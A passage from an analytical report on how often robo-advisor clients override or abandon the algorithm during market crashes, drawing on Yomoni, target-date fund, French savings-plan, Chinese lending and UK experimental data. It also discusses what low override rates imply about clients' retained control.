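According to Munnell's *Few 401(k) Participants Changed Portfolio Allocation When Market Tanked*, the Morningstar data started with snapshots of each account on 31 December 2019 and 31 March 2020. Someone who sold all their stocks on 12 March and bought them back on 27 March could therefore look as if they had done nothing. Probably few people did this, because the market had been recovering for only about a week when the quarter ended. Anyone who sold in March and bought back in April would still show up, so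 these data are better than year-end balances for studying a crash.

Much of the gap between 2.1% and 16.6% probably comes from differences between the investors in each group. People who choose their own funds have shown that they want to make investment decisions, and many would trade more than average in any product. They also have to rebalance their portfolios themselves. Someone who bought stocks in March to get back to 60% might count as having changed their portfolio, while a target-date fund makes the same trade automatically.

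Default enrolment removes part of this problem, because the employer picks the default and workers don't sort themselves by how much they trust algorithms. But some of these workers may not know they have a managed account, so their calm is a poor guide to how people who deliberately signed up with Wealthfront or Yomoni will react to a crash.

Holden and colleagues found that about 2.7% of savers fully invested in target-date funds moved at least some of their money elsewhere each year. That is about 0.7% a quarter, a very rough baseline for calm markets, which would make the 2.1% in early 2020 roughly three times the normal rate. But the two studies count different things, and Holden and colleagues' figure for 2020 as a whole was only slightly higher than for the years on either side. Either many of the people who left early in 2020 had returned by December, or the true ratio is lower than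 three.

The direction of the trades suggests that fear played a part. InvestmentNews' *401(k) trading didn't hurt returns for participants in Q1* reports figures from Alight Solutions, which administers retirement plans. As the market fell, people who traded tended to move from stocks to bonds and similar investments. In April, money moved the other way on more days.

Withdrawals, however, rose sharply among people who had lost their jobs. InvestmentNews notes that many people within 20 years of retirement cashed in target-date funds early. These withdrawals are hard to count as overrides, because people who lose a job need cash and gain access to savings they generally couldn't withdraw while they had it.

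### Withdrawals from Yomoni

For a robo-advisor that clients choose for themselves, the best public record of the crash comes from Boulu-Reshef and Jones, who tabulated deposits and withdrawals at Yomoni for each month from January 2018 to October 2021. They count closing an account as a withdrawal. (Jones also worked at Yomoni as an associate researcher from 2021, according to Jones's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024).)

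| | Withdrawals per month | Amount per month | Withdrawals per 100 clients (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 average | 98 | €0.83 million | 1.0 |
| January and February 2020 average | 68 | €0.64 million | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| March 2020 | 141 | €2.51 million | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| April 2020 | 66 | €0.70 million | 0.5 |

The last column uses estimates of Yomoni's client numbers. The paper gives 9,900 sign-ups by the end of June 2019 and 15,191 a year later, and the industry group France FinTech reports 40% customer growth in the first half of 2020. For each month, the lower estimate assumes steady growth between the two sign-up totals, and the higher one assumes the faster growth that France FinTech reports for early 2020.

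Yomoni's clients made more withdrawals in March 2020 than in any other month in the record, about 2.1 times the average for January and February and about 1.4 times the 2019 average. But Yomoni had far fewer clients in 2019, so withdrawals per client in March 2020 were hardly different from those in an average month of 2019. Clients were more likely to withdraw in May 2019 than during the crash, since they made 129 withdrawals that month from a client base about a quarter smaller.

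The months around March 2020 are a fairer baseline than 2019, because withdrawals dropped in late 2019, from 114 in October to 50 in December, and stayed low even as the company grew. Perhaps this was because a growing share of clients had only just joined and had little reason to take their money out yet. The other 11 months of 2020 averaged 71 withdrawals and ranged from 55 to 88. Compared with those months, withdrawals doubled in March and then returned to normal the next month.

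But the 2019 data is still a reason for caution. If withdrawal rates can halve without any obvious cause, a doubling in one month isn't as extraordinary as it sounds. Compared only with the 2019 average, the March rate shows little sign of panic.

The total amount withdrawn rose to about four times the average for January and February. It rose more than the number of withdrawals because the average withdrawal nearly doubled, from around €9,400 to €17,800. Clients with larger accounts may have been more likely to react, or people who would normally take out a small sum may have taken everything. The table can't separate these explanations, and with only 141 withdrawals, a few very large ones would make a big difference to the total.

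Falling prices seem a more likely cause of the March withdrawals than the lockdown. France's first lockdown ran from 17 March to 10 May, so it covered all of April, when stocks were recovering and withdrawals were back to 66. There were also only 66 withdrawals in November 2020, when France was in its second lockdown for most of the month. If clients had mainly needed cash to live on, withdrawals should have stayed high as people went longer without their usual income. However, French support schemes protected many incomes, and some people may have withdrawn money as a precaution in March and then found that they didn't need it.

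### Changing the risk profile

A frightened client can also stay with Yomoni and switch to a safer profile, but the withdrawal figures don't include these switches. Boulu-Reshef and Jones leave them to a separate working paper by Sylvain Benoit, Jérémy Dudek and Jones, *Managing a Lazy Investment: Being Actively Passive*, which was under review in 2024.

Anytime's *Robo-advisors seek to reassure investors in the face of Covid-19* reports that, by Yomoni's own figures at the time, almost 98% of the company's roughly 16,000 managed accounts still had the client's original risk profile. The remaining 2% or so would be somewhat more than 320 accounts, over twice the number of withdrawals in March. The accounts that changed were already among the most cautious, and their owners reduced their stocks even further.

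If "started with" is meant literally, the 2% includes people who changed their profile long before the crash, so the share who changed it because of the crash would be lower. But the 2% would also leave out anyone who switched to a safer profile and back again. As with Betterment in 2015, there is no figure for a calm period to compare it with.

Yomoni also reported a huge number of calls from worried clients who wanted a more cautious profile, and advised them to think long-term and not try to outsmart the markets. So more clients considered overriding the algorithm than did so. Some callers presumably changed their minds after talking to someone, and others may have felt better once they had confirmed that they could switch. A call log would show how many people wanted to override much better than the record of completed changes does. At Advize, another French service, only a few customers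 asked to review their savings, though some others reduced their risk.

Website outages can also keep override rates low by preventing clients from acting. InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020) reported that Betterment and Wealthfront stayed online in the last week of February 2020, while some popular brokerages did not. Betterment and Wealthfront clients could therefore leave at the start of the crash.

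### What clients remembered

In August 2020, the research firm Dalbar surveyed nearly 500 North American robo-advisor clients and 500 people with a human adviser. Cashing out was the most common way investors went against advice, according to BenefitsPRO. Robo-advisor clients were generally less likely to follow recommendations than those with a human adviser, except for advice to invest more, which they followed 71% of the time.

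This fits the idea that selling is the typical override in a crash, but the published results don't include how many people sold. The survey also took place after US stocks had recovered. Of the robo-advisor clients, 92% were inclined to stay with their service, and 90% thought it had increased their balance. A survey of current clients probably missed people who sold in March and left for good, and those who stayed may have remembered being calmer than they were.

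Two-thirds of the robo-advisor clients wanted better suggestions for protecting their investments during the crisis, compared with 48% of people with human advisers. Many clients seem to have had doubts about the algorithm but not acted on them.

### Deposits during the crash

While some Yomoni clients took money out, many more put money in. The number of unscheduled deposits, which clients make on their own initiative, rose 50%, from 2,529 in February 2020 to 3,785 in March. There were about 27 of these deposits for every withdrawal.

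A deposit isn't an override, because the algorithm invests it according to the same target allocation. But a client who adds money because stocks have fallen is trying to time the market, and increases their total investment in stocks without a recommendation from the algorithm. Boulu-Reshef and Jones describe the deposits as some evidence of market timing.

New clients' opening deposits are part of the 3,785, so the total alone doesn't show how existing clients behaved. To deal with this, Boulu-Reshef and Jones followed fixed groups of people who had joined by certain dates, and took account of characteristics such as income, age and financial knowledge. They define the crash as 20 February to 7 April. Before the lockdown began, the odds that a client made an unscheduled deposit on a given day were about 48% higher than usual for people who had joined by June 2018, and 53% higher for people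 who had joined in the following year. (The paper labels its estimates as changes in probability, but some similar ones are larger than 1, which would be impossible, so these percentages treat them as changes in the logarithm of the odds.)

Yomoni's customers made about 50% more unscheduled deposits in March than in February, but the average deposit fell by almost a third, to €2,691. The total therefore hardly changed, rising from €9.9 million to €10.2 million. After adding scheduled deposits and subtracting withdrawals, Yomoni took in about €8.6 million in March, 13% less than in February.

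The paper concludes that clients made particularly large deposits during the crash, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller average. It estimates that the average value per day rose by only about €7. An increase that small would make sense if the average included days when a client deposited nothing. The average would then rise simply because deposits became more frequent.

Clients can also cancel their scheduled monthly deposits. Boulu-Reshef and Jones find that both the crash and the lockdown made long-standing clients less likely to make these deposits, and infer that people lowered their long-term savings plans. However, their model also includes a large positive effect for the period when the two overlapped, so the overall change in March is unclear. The total number of scheduled deposits kept rising throughout the spring.

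People without robo-advisors also rushed to buy. The French markets regulator, the AMF, found in *Retail investor behaviour during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) that 150,000 customers of French financial institutions bought shares in the SBF 120, an index of large French companies, for the first time in at least two years. The extra deposits at Yomoni may therefore have had little to do with trust in its algorithm.

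### An algorithm that sold

If a client leaves a typical robo-advisor alone in a crash, it rebalances by buying stocks. Some algorithms sell instead. Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, studied an investment platform where people could manage their own funds, use a robo-advisor, or do both. They matched robo-advisor users with similar non-users and compared how the two groups fared in the 2020 crash.

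As the market fell, the algorithm moved its clients into less risky funds, while the human investors kept about the same level of risk. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024) adds that the platform was in Taiwan and the study covered the four weeks on either side of 24 February 2020. An average investor with $43,208 lost $1,599 less with the robo-advisor, about 3.7% of the portfolio. Both groups traded about equally often, so the algorithm didn't do better just by trading more.

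The advantage came from the assets that the algorithm managed, not from those that users managed themselves. In normal markets, the two groups had similar returns. This makes it less likely that robo-advisor users were simply better investors, though matching can only account for characteristics the researchers could observe.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often clients overrode the algorithm, but their findings help in interpreting override rates. A nervous client in Taiwan who wanted fewer stocks had no reason to object to what the algorithm was doing, while the same client at Yomoni would have had to change profile or withdraw. If the Taiwanese service had a lower override rate than Yomoni in the crash, the reason could simply be that its algorithm did what frightened clients wanted.

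Investors who managed their own money on this platform traded often but didn't reduce their risk, which most people wouldn't call panic selling. They seem to have lost more because they held on to risky funds, at least over those four weeks. Mochen Yang, one of the researchers, nevertheless recommends robo-advisors to amateurs who are likely to panic.

### Other market falls

The Yomoni record also covers a smaller fall in late 2018, when the US S&P 500 index dropped by nearly 20% between September and 26 December. From October to December, clients made an average of 82 withdrawals a month, up 15% from 71 in the previous three months. But the number of clients also grew by about 10%, so the rate per client barely changed. The amount withdrawn doubled because withdrawals in November and December were larger.

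The number then jumped to 119 in January 2019, when stocks were recovering. The average withdrawal that month was only about €4,200. January wasn't a busy month for withdrawals in the other years, so some clients may have waited for prices to improve before leaving. If this is common, comparing crash months with all other months will underestimate the effect of a crash, because some of the overrides it causes will be counted in the calm months.

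Stocks fell more slowly in 2022 than in 2020, and bonds fell too. US stocks lost about 19% over the year and bonds about 13%. These losses would have left a 60/40 portfolio with 58.3% in stocks, less than two percentage points below its target. With a five-point threshold, a service that needed clients' approval to rebalance would have had no reason to send them a proposal, so they would have had nothing to refuse. Clients also had less to gain than in 2020 by moving from stocks to bonds.

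Most studies of robo-advisor clients end too early to cover 2022, but Holden and colleagues' data on target-date funds include that year and show no cluster of exits. The share of savers who were still fully invested fell by about one percentage point, the smallest drop in any of the five years after 2017. The savers most inclined to leave had perhaps already gone. Still, 2022 seems like a reasonable test of whether people will abandon an automatic arrangement, because stocks and bonds both lost money that year.

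In April 2025, by contrast, US stocks fell by about 12% in four trading days after President Trump announced new tariffs. Wealthfront reported that deposits to its investment accounts rose sharply on 3 April, the first of those days. In its March survey, only 16% of the clients who responded had expected the market to rise over the next six months, and more than three-quarters had thought a crash at least somewhat probable.

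Higher deposits on the first day don't rule out higher withdrawals over the next three days, when stocks fell further. The people who deposited money may also not have been the worried ones. A better test would compare withdrawals and risk-score changes on each day in April with those on a normal day, and Wealthfront would have the records to do this.

Investors without robo-advisors behaved in similar ways. Robinhood, where most customers pick their own investments, took in a record amount that month (McKenna, 2025, *Robinhood says customers deposited a record $6.5 billion in April*). Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Reuters that most investors were staying the course, but that clients had been reducing their risk and moving some money into bonds and non-US stocks (Nguyen and McGee, 2025). The same article reported that trading at Schwab reached record levels early in the month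 and that 61% of clients described themselves as bearish, up from 32% in the first quarter. These figures cover Schwab's clients in general, not specifically those using its robo-advisor.

Betterment's *Retail Investor Survey 2025* (2025) suggests that many robo-advisor clients see their losses and decide to do nothing, rather than failing to notice them. In the survey, 95% of people who used robo-advisors or other digital investing platforms were likely to know how their portfolios were performing, compared with 75% of those who didn't. But Betterment has an interest in this result, and people may overstate how closely they follow their investments.

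No robo-advisor seems to have published override rates for the falls in share prices in 2026. Growth in a company's total assets is no substitute, because it combines new deposits, market returns and cash accounts.

### Which overrides rise, and from what base

The table separates the figures by type of override to make them easier to compare. It also includes Bianchi and Brière's finding that investors responded less to alerts in falling markets, and the effect of losses on whether clients left Vanguard's hybrid service.

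| Override | Calm rate | Rate in a fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rebalancing after an alert (French savings plans, 2018 and 2020) | 52% of alerts | 77.5% of alerts | 1.5 |
| Withdrawing money (Yomoni, March 2020) | 0.5 to 0.6 per 100 clients a month | 1.0 to 1.1 per 100 clients a month | about 2 |
| Leaving the service after a loss (Vanguard, low-retention advisers, 2014 to 2018) | 0.44% a month | 0.62% a month | 1.4 |
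| Changing a target-date investment (US plans, early 2020) | about 0.7% a quarter | 2.1% a quarter | perhaps 3 |
| Changing the risk profile (Yomoni, spring 2020) | unknown | about 2% of accounts at most | unknown |

The Vanguard row is the least relevant to a crash, because those clients' losses were mostly small. The calm rate and the crash rate for target-date funds come from different studies, so the ratio between them is the least reliable.

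Failing to rebalance has one of the lowest ratios in the table but by far the largest increase, about 25 more unanswered proposals per 100 alerts. The crash added only about one withdrawal per 200 Yomoni clients. Part of this difference arises because one rate is per alert and the other is per client, and many of the extra unanswered alerts may reflect inattention rather than disagreement with the algorithm.

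Overrides that require investors to act probably cluster in crashes, when their rate may double or triple for a month or a quarter. The usual rate is so low that even when it triples, about 98% of investors make no change. The effect on a company can be larger than the number of overrides suggests. At Yomoni in March 2020, the money withdrawn rose about twice as much as the number of withdrawals.

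## Do overrides leave investors better or worse off?

Clients of the French savings-plan service would have earned only about 0.05 percentage points more a year, on average, if the algorithm had made every trade it proposed. A few clients lost several points a year by overriding the algorithm, and a few gained even more. In peer-to-peer lending, people who kept changing how much they used a robo-advisor earned lower returns, though poor returns may have caused the changes. The evidence from an online experiment is clearer, but the researchers designed the experiment so that the algorithm was right.

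### The forgone return

To find out what an override cost, we need to compare the return the client earned with the return the algorithm would have earned if the client had left it alone:

cost of overriding = return if left alone − return earned

A negative cost means the override left the investor better off. Comparing clients who override with clients who don't would be much less useful, because the two groups may already hold different portfolios.

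For a portfolio of stocks and bonds, ignoring a rebalancing proposal has this cost over the next month:

cost = (target share in stocks − actual share) × (return on stocks − return on bonds)

Suppose a 30% fall in stocks leaves a client with 51.2% in stocks, against a target of 60%. If the client ignores the proposal to rebalance to 60%, and stocks gain 10% the next month while bonds stay flat, the client's return is 0.088 × 10%, or 0.88 percentage points, lower than it would have been. If stocks lose another 10% instead, the return is 0.88 points higher.

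Bianchi and Brière made this comparison for the French subscribers from September 2017 to June 2021. For each alert, they calculated what the client would have earned over the following month by making the proposed trade immediately and in full. Trades within these plans are free, so automatic rebalancing would have added no trading costs.

The average cost was 0.054% a year, or €5.40 on €10,000, according to the results section of the accepted manuscript. The introduction gives 0.025%, but the higher figure fits the other numbers better. Automatic rebalancing would have returned 12.85% over the full period, while clients earned 12.61%, a gap of just under 0.06% a year. In a 2024 presentation, Bianchi and Brière also put the cost at 0.05%. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science* in January 2026 describes the cost only as "not large".

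A small average cost doesn't mean that clients chose well. They received alerts in 8.6% of months and failed to rebalance after 56% of them. When an alert arrived, the share in stocks was 6.2 percentage points from its target on average. Suppose every ignored alert proposed buying stocks, and stocks then beat the rest of the portfolio by 1% in a month. The average cost would be

12 × 8.6% × 56% × 6.2% × 1% ≈ 0.036% a year

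Clients who decided at random how to respond to each alert would have had a similarly tiny cost on average, because the decisions were rare and the trades were small.

The calculation also covers only how clients responded to alerts, so it doesn't measure the cost of selling everything. If stocks in the same 60/40 portfolio of 10,000 fall by 30% and then climb back to their old price, a client who ignores the rebalancing proposal ends up about 309 behind one who accepts it. A client who sells all their stocks at the bottom and stays out ends up about 2,109 behind the one who accepts, almost seven times as much.

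### Winners and losers

Individual clients' results varied widely around the average. The table ranks clients by how much they would have gained from automatic rebalancing.

| Position in the cost distribution | Annual return under automatic rebalancing, compared with actual return |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.1 points higher |
| Top 5% | 2.9 points higher |
| Top 10% | 0.7 points higher |
| Top 25% | 0.4 points higher |
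| Bottom 25% | 0.3 points lower |
| Bottom 10% | 1.0 point lower |
| Bottom 5% | 1.3 points lower |
| Bottom 1% | 8.7 points lower |

For about half of clients, then, deciding for themselves instead of using full automation made a difference of less than half a point a year. Ordinary drift can't explain the extremes, because a client who was 6.2 points below target when stocks fell 10% would have saved only about 0.6 points. The biggest winners had probably moved much further from their targets. Someone with a 60% target who had sold all their stocks before the same fall would have saved six points.

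The average client ignored only about two alerts in the whole period, so luck alone would produce large winners and losers. Some clients may have known better than the algorithm, but the bottom of the table isn't good evidence of it. Bianchi and Brière don't report whether the clients who gained in the first two years gained again in the next two, which would be one way to check. Their conclusion that market conditions matter more than age, sex or wealth is based on an analysis of who rebalanced and who followed the proposal, not who profited.

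### Why the period matters

Stocks recovered quickly after both market falls in the French data, so ignoring a proposal to buy in March 2020 looked like a mistake by the end of April. In the decline that began in 2007, US stocks took about 17 months to reach the bottom, and ignoring a similar proposal would have looked like a good decision for much of that time.

Rising markets have the opposite effect. After a long rise, the algorithm proposes selling stocks, and a client who ignores it earns more while the rise continues. The 0.054% is the net effect of ignoring both kinds of alert over less than four years, and a different mix of rises and falls could easily have changed its sign.

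The estimated benefit of the service itself is just as sensitive. Bianchi and Brière find that subscribing raised returns by 2.6 percentage points a year. They warn that the period is short and repeat the analysis with "expected" returns. The result is much the same, and they conclude that luck wasn't responsible. But they calculate those expected returns from actual stock and bond market returns, so a lucky period for stocks would still raise the estimate. When they assume constant expected returns, the gain drops to between 0.5 and 1 point. They don't repeat either check for their estimate of the returns lost by letting clients decide.

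Another of their results is hard to reconcile with such a low cost. They compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had declined the service but already held roughly the share of stocks it recommended. Subscribers earned 1.2 points a year more, which Bianchi and Brière attribute to better rebalancing. If acting on 44% of alerts was worth that much, ignoring the other 56% should have cost far more than 0.054%. Clients may have acted on the alerts that mattered most. It seems at least as likely that the people who declined differed from subscribers in other ways, and that rebalancing added less than 1.2 points.

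In his TSE interview, Bianchi points out that the study covers only five years. He hopes that clients who make their own decisions will learn from them. If they do, later gains might make up for an early mistake, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Peer-to-peer lending websites let people lend money directly to strangers, who may not pay it back. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a large Chinese platform that launched a free robo-advisor in April 2015. The software estimated each loan's chance of default and then bid on loans that matched how much risk the lender would accept. Lenders could turn it off at any time and pick loans themselves.

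The researchers had the complete bidding records of 4,374 randomly selected lenders from January 2015 to June 2016. The median lender had invested about 33,000 yuan in total, and 63% used the robo-advisor at least once. For each month, they calculated the share of each lender's bids that went through the robo-advisor.

Lenders used the robo-advisor less when more of its loans had defaulted the month before, and used it more when more of their own picks had. Defaults from two months earlier made no clear difference. Neither did the rate of return, perhaps because defaults are easier to notice.

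The reaction was small, however. Ge and colleagues' estimate implies that doubling the number of defaults lowers the robo-advisor's share of bids by about one percentage point. They write that a 1% increase in defaults lowers the share by 1.4%, but that doesn't match their model, which uses the logarithm of the number of defaults.

They then looked at whether lenders who adjusted more earned less. In one version of the analysis, they measured adjustment by the standard deviation of a lender's monthly robo-advisor share, which would be about 0.5 for a lender who alternated each month between using the service for every bid and for none. According to the paper's text, that lender would earn about 0.6 percentage points a year less than one whose share never changed. The results table seems to swap the estimates for the paper's two samples, and its figures imply a loss of about 1.2 points. Lenders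 earned around 1% a month on average, so either loss would be noticeable but small relative to their returns.

Ge and colleagues also compared the fifth of lenders who adjusted most with the fifth who adjusted least, after matching them on their investments and personal characteristics. Among the 134 lenders in the larger matched group, those who adjusted least earned 4.9% on their completed loans, and those who adjusted most earned 4.2%. A stricter match left only 59 lenders, and the gap of 1.2 percentage points between them could more easily be due to chance.

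Ge and colleagues conclude that people would do better not to intervene in the algorithm's decisions. The main problem is that their own results suggest another explanation for the link between adjustments and lower returns. Defaults reduce a lender's return and also prompt the lender to change how much they use the robo-advisor. An unlucky lender would therefore earn lower returns and make more adjustments, even if the adjustments did no harm. Matching lenders by age, experience and type of loan doesn't remove this problem.

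Two other results don't fit the conclusion well. Lenders who made a larger share of their bids through the robo-advisor also earned lower returns, after accounting for how much they adjusted their use of it. If these correlations were causal, lenders would benefit from using the robo-advisor less, as well as more steadily. Returns also didn't clearly differ between lenders who mostly adjusted towards the robo-advisor and those who mostly adjusted away from it, so the lower returns don't seem to come specifically from abandoning it after a bad month.

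A forgone-return calculation like the French one would be more convincing. Ge and colleagues couldn't do it, because they didn't know which loans were available at any given time or which ones the software would have chosen.

### When the algorithm is right by design

In the UK experiment, Lambrecht and colleagues knew exactly what the algorithm would have done each week. They randomly assigned participants to the three groups (no advice, advice only, and automatic trades with an override). They also registered their main analyses in advance, which made it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

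Each week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined the return on every asset. Participants started with assets A and B and gained access to C in week 4 and D in week 7.

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10% | −10% | −10% |
| B | +180% | −90% | −90% |
| C | −90% | +180% | −90% |
| D | +20% | +20% | −64% |

Asset D looks attractive because it makes money two weeks out of three, but a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C does better in every case, returning +23%, +23% and −58%. The algorithm never bought D. One participant emailed the researchers to say that D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would overrule the algorithm from then on. People with no help put about 14% of their money into D, compared with about 5% in each of the other groups.

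How often participants overrode the algorithm depends on how large a change counts as an override. In the 2023 version of the paper, Lambrecht and colleagues counted a participant as following the advice if the amount in each asset was within 10% of the recommendation. By that measure, the automatic group departed from the advice in 18% of all weeks and in 29% of the weeks when they visited the site. The advice-only group departed from it in 75% of all weeks and in 56% of the weeks when they visited.

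To measure the damage, the researchers used the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that a person would value as much as a risky portfolio. This accounts for the fact that a cautious person may be happy to give up some expected return for safety. If c is the certainty equivalent of £1 invested for a week, the loss over the ten weeks is

loss = £50 × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀ for the algorithm's portfolios − the same product for the participant's portfolios)

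| Group | Average loss | Share holding only asset A in the final week |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | £10.00 | 39% |
| Advice only | £5.37 | 25% |
| Automatic, with an override | £2.55 | 0.4% |

A participant who always followed the algorithm would have lost nothing by this measure, so the whole £2.55 loss comes from overriding. It is about 5% of the starting £50, far more than the French clients lost in a year. But the French clients weren't choosing between assets that could lose 90% in a week, so this result is better evidence that overriding loses money than of how much it loses. Compared with no help, advice alone saved participants £4.63, and carrying out the advice automatically saved another £2.82.

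Offering an algorithm didn't attract more people to the experiment. About 80% of each group gave an email address to take part. The groups differed more later, when many people without automatic trades held only asset A, the experiment's version of cash. Lambrecht and colleagues see this as a sign that automatic trading keeps people invested.

That is true in a narrow sense, but the others didn't necessarily flee from risk. The no-advice and advice-only groups started with all their money in A, so anyone who did nothing stayed there. Participants in the automatic group would have had to override the algorithm to hold only A. For the most cautious participants, the algorithm recommended keeping 93% in A from week 4 onwards, so holding 100% was only a small departure.

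The larger limitation is that the researchers defined the algorithm's portfolio as the best one for each participant, so an override could never improve on it. They inferred each person's attitude to risk from a single choice among five gambles. Someone who chose carelessly, then used the override to get the portfolio they really wanted, would count as making a mistake.

### A bad month or a lost job

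The experiment provides the best evidence that people override in response to losses that carry no useful information. Active participants in the automatic group strayed further from the recommendation after a bad week. Each week's outcome was independent of the last, so they had learned nothing new about the assets, and their circumstances in the experiment had not changed.

The lending study is weaker evidence for this view. The robo-advisor was new, and lenders had good reason to judge it partly by whether its loans defaulted. Cutting its share of bids by one percentage point after defaults double could be an overreaction or sensible caution, depending on how well one month's defaults predict the next month's, which Ge and colleagues didn't test.

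Overrides can also correct an algorithm that lacks an important fact. For example, a client with 10,000 in a 60/40 portfolio might lose their job and expect to need 9,000 for living costs over the next few months. If stocks fall by 30%, the portfolio will be worth 8,200, which is less than the client needs. The client's questionnaire answers were accurate when they gave them, but holding 60% in stocks is now too risky, so selling the stocks is reasonable.

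Suppose the client sells and stocks then rise by 10%. A forgone-return calculation would show a cost of 600, even though the client has avoided the risk of being unable to pay the rent. Now suppose another client, whose job is secure, panics and sells just before stocks fall by 10%. The calculation would show a gain of 600. Both figures correctly measure what happened to the money, but they are a poor guide to whether selling was a good decision.

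Withdrawals from US retirement plans rose among people who lost their jobs in 2020, so this problem isn't just theoretical. But neither field study recorded job losses. The closest measure in the French data is the size of each employee's annual bonus, which made almost no difference to whether they acted on an alert. This is weak evidence, because a bonus is a poor indicator of whether someone is about to run out of money.

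We can therefore use the field evidence to estimate roughly what ignoring alerts cost clients in one period, but not to tell whether they ignored them out of fear or because they needed cash. Comparing market falls would help. Few French clients would have had a sudden need for cash in late 2018, when stocks fell without a recession, while in March 2020 people lost income as prices fell. If clients ignored alerts just as often in 2018, need would be a less convincing explanation, but we can't tell whether they did from Bianchi and Brière's combined rate.

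## What do override rates show about retained control?

A low override rate could come from clients with full control over their money or from clients with almost none. Retained control is the client's ability to notice what the algorithm does, judge it and change it. The override rate measures how often clients use that ability, and many who could step in don't want to.

### Four explanations of a low rate

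Clients may leave an algorithm alone because they agree with it, because they aren't paying attention, because they don't know they can intervene, or because intervening is too much trouble. All four can operate at once:

override rate = share who disagree × share of those who notice × share of those who know what they can do × share of those who go through with it

Suppose two services each report that 2% of clients override the algorithm in a month. At the first, only 2% disagree with it, and all of them act. At the second, 40% disagree, but only a fifth of those are paying attention, half of the attentive ones know about the controls, and half of those who know finish the process (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2%). The published rates are the same, although 38% of the second service's clients have a portfolio they would object to and have done nothing about it.

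A firm could tell the explanations apart with fairly simple experiments on random groups of clients.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The rate stays low even when clients must choose between the current allocation and others, with nothing preselected |
| Inattention | The rate rises when the firm tells clients what the algorithm is about to do |
| Ignorance of the option | The rate rises when the firm tells clients who already log in regularly that they can change the allocation |
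| Friction | Many clients start to make a change and give up, and the rate rises when the firm removes a step |

The messages have to be separate, because an email that describes the next trade and links to a page for changing it addresses inattention, ignorance and friction together. If the override rate then rose, the firm couldn't tell which one had mattered. A firm that only made the button easier to find might see little change because few clients ever look, and wrongly conclude that everyone agrees with its trades.

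Inattention has the best evidence. The French savers' email alerts raised rebalancing far more than similar market moves did among people who got no email. In his interview with TSE, Bianchi compares the alerts to a fitness tracker, which helps mainly by making people notice what they are doing. Many of the worried clients who called Yomoni apparently never changed their profile, which hints at friction. Ignorance is the least studied of the four, as none of the main studies surveyed clients on whether they knew what they could change.

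### The same clients under two designs

A simple model shows how much the design of a service affects its override rate. Let a be the share of clients who are attentive and d the share who disagree with the algorithm. Assume that attentive clients are no more likely to disagree than anyone else, and that everyone who wants to act can.

In an automatic design, a client overrides a trade only if they pay attention (probability a) and disagree (probability d), so the override rate is a × d. In an approval design, the trade happens only if the client pays attention and agrees, which has probability a × (1 − d). The share of proposals not carried out is therefore 1 − a(1 − d).

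| Situation | a | d | Override rate, automatic design | Proposals not carried out, approval design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% | 73% |
| Crash, more disagreement | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 82% |
| Crash, less attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 91% |
| Crash, both changes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% | 94% |

In the calm market, the same people with the same wishes have an override rate of 3% or 73%, depending on the service's design, so we can't determine which service's clients keep more control by comparing rates across designs.

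Ratios are no more reliable to compare than levels. When disagreement rises from 10% to 40%, the rate quadruples in the automatic design but grows by only about an eighth in the approval design. The rate rises by nine percentage points in both designs, because the increase equals *a* multiplied by the change in *d*. Percentage-point increases are therefore safer to compare than levels or ratios, as long as attention stays the same.

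If clients pay less attention instead, the two rates move in opposite directions, because fewer clients override the automatic service and more proposals lapse at the service that needs approval. This could easily happen in a real crash, since Vanguard's clients logged in less when markets fell.

The French figures show how little we can infer from one design alone. Clients rebalanced after 48% of alerts in ordinary markets and 22.5% in falling ones. If we treat every rebalancing as an acceptance, which is roughly right, these are values of a(1 − d), where a is the share who paid attention and d is the share of those who disagreed. Perhaps d was 10% throughout and attention fell from 53% to 25%. Or perhaps attention was 60% throughout and disagreement rose from 20% to about 63%. Both accounts fit the figures, but they have very different implications for how much clients trusted the algorithm.

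A firm could solve for both unknowns by randomly assigning clients to the two designs. If x is the override rate in the automatic design and y is the share of proposals not carried out in the approval design, then a = 1 − y + x and d = x ÷ a.

Lambrecht and colleagues' UK experiment assigned people at random, so we can use it to test the model. In weeks when participants visited the site, they departed from the advice 29% of the time if the algorithm traded for them and 56% of the time if they had to enter the trades themselves. Under the model, both figures should equal d. Differences in attention don't explain the gap, because the departure rates for all weeks, 18% and 75%, imply that about 62% of the automatic group and 57% of the advice-only group were paying attention in a typical week.

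So the default also affected people who were looking at the screen. Entering the trades took some effort, and people may be more inclined to accept a portfolio already in place. If 29% of visitors had disagreed in both groups, the advice-only group would have departed from the advice in about 60% of weeks instead of 75%. The real gap between designs is therefore probably larger than the model predicts.

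### Is an unused right still control?

A right that most clients never use can still protect them, because other clients use it. Wealthfront halved the fee on its risk-parity fund after complaints, and clients who had never opened the email about the fund paid less too. This protection only covers problems that somebody notices, so it couldn't help Schwab's clients while they didn't know why they held cash.

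Philosophers have studied a related problem in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, may lack the information or options to influence what happens. They may also misunderstand what the machine can do, or be unable to respond in time.

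Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions instead. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* specifies that this person must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility.

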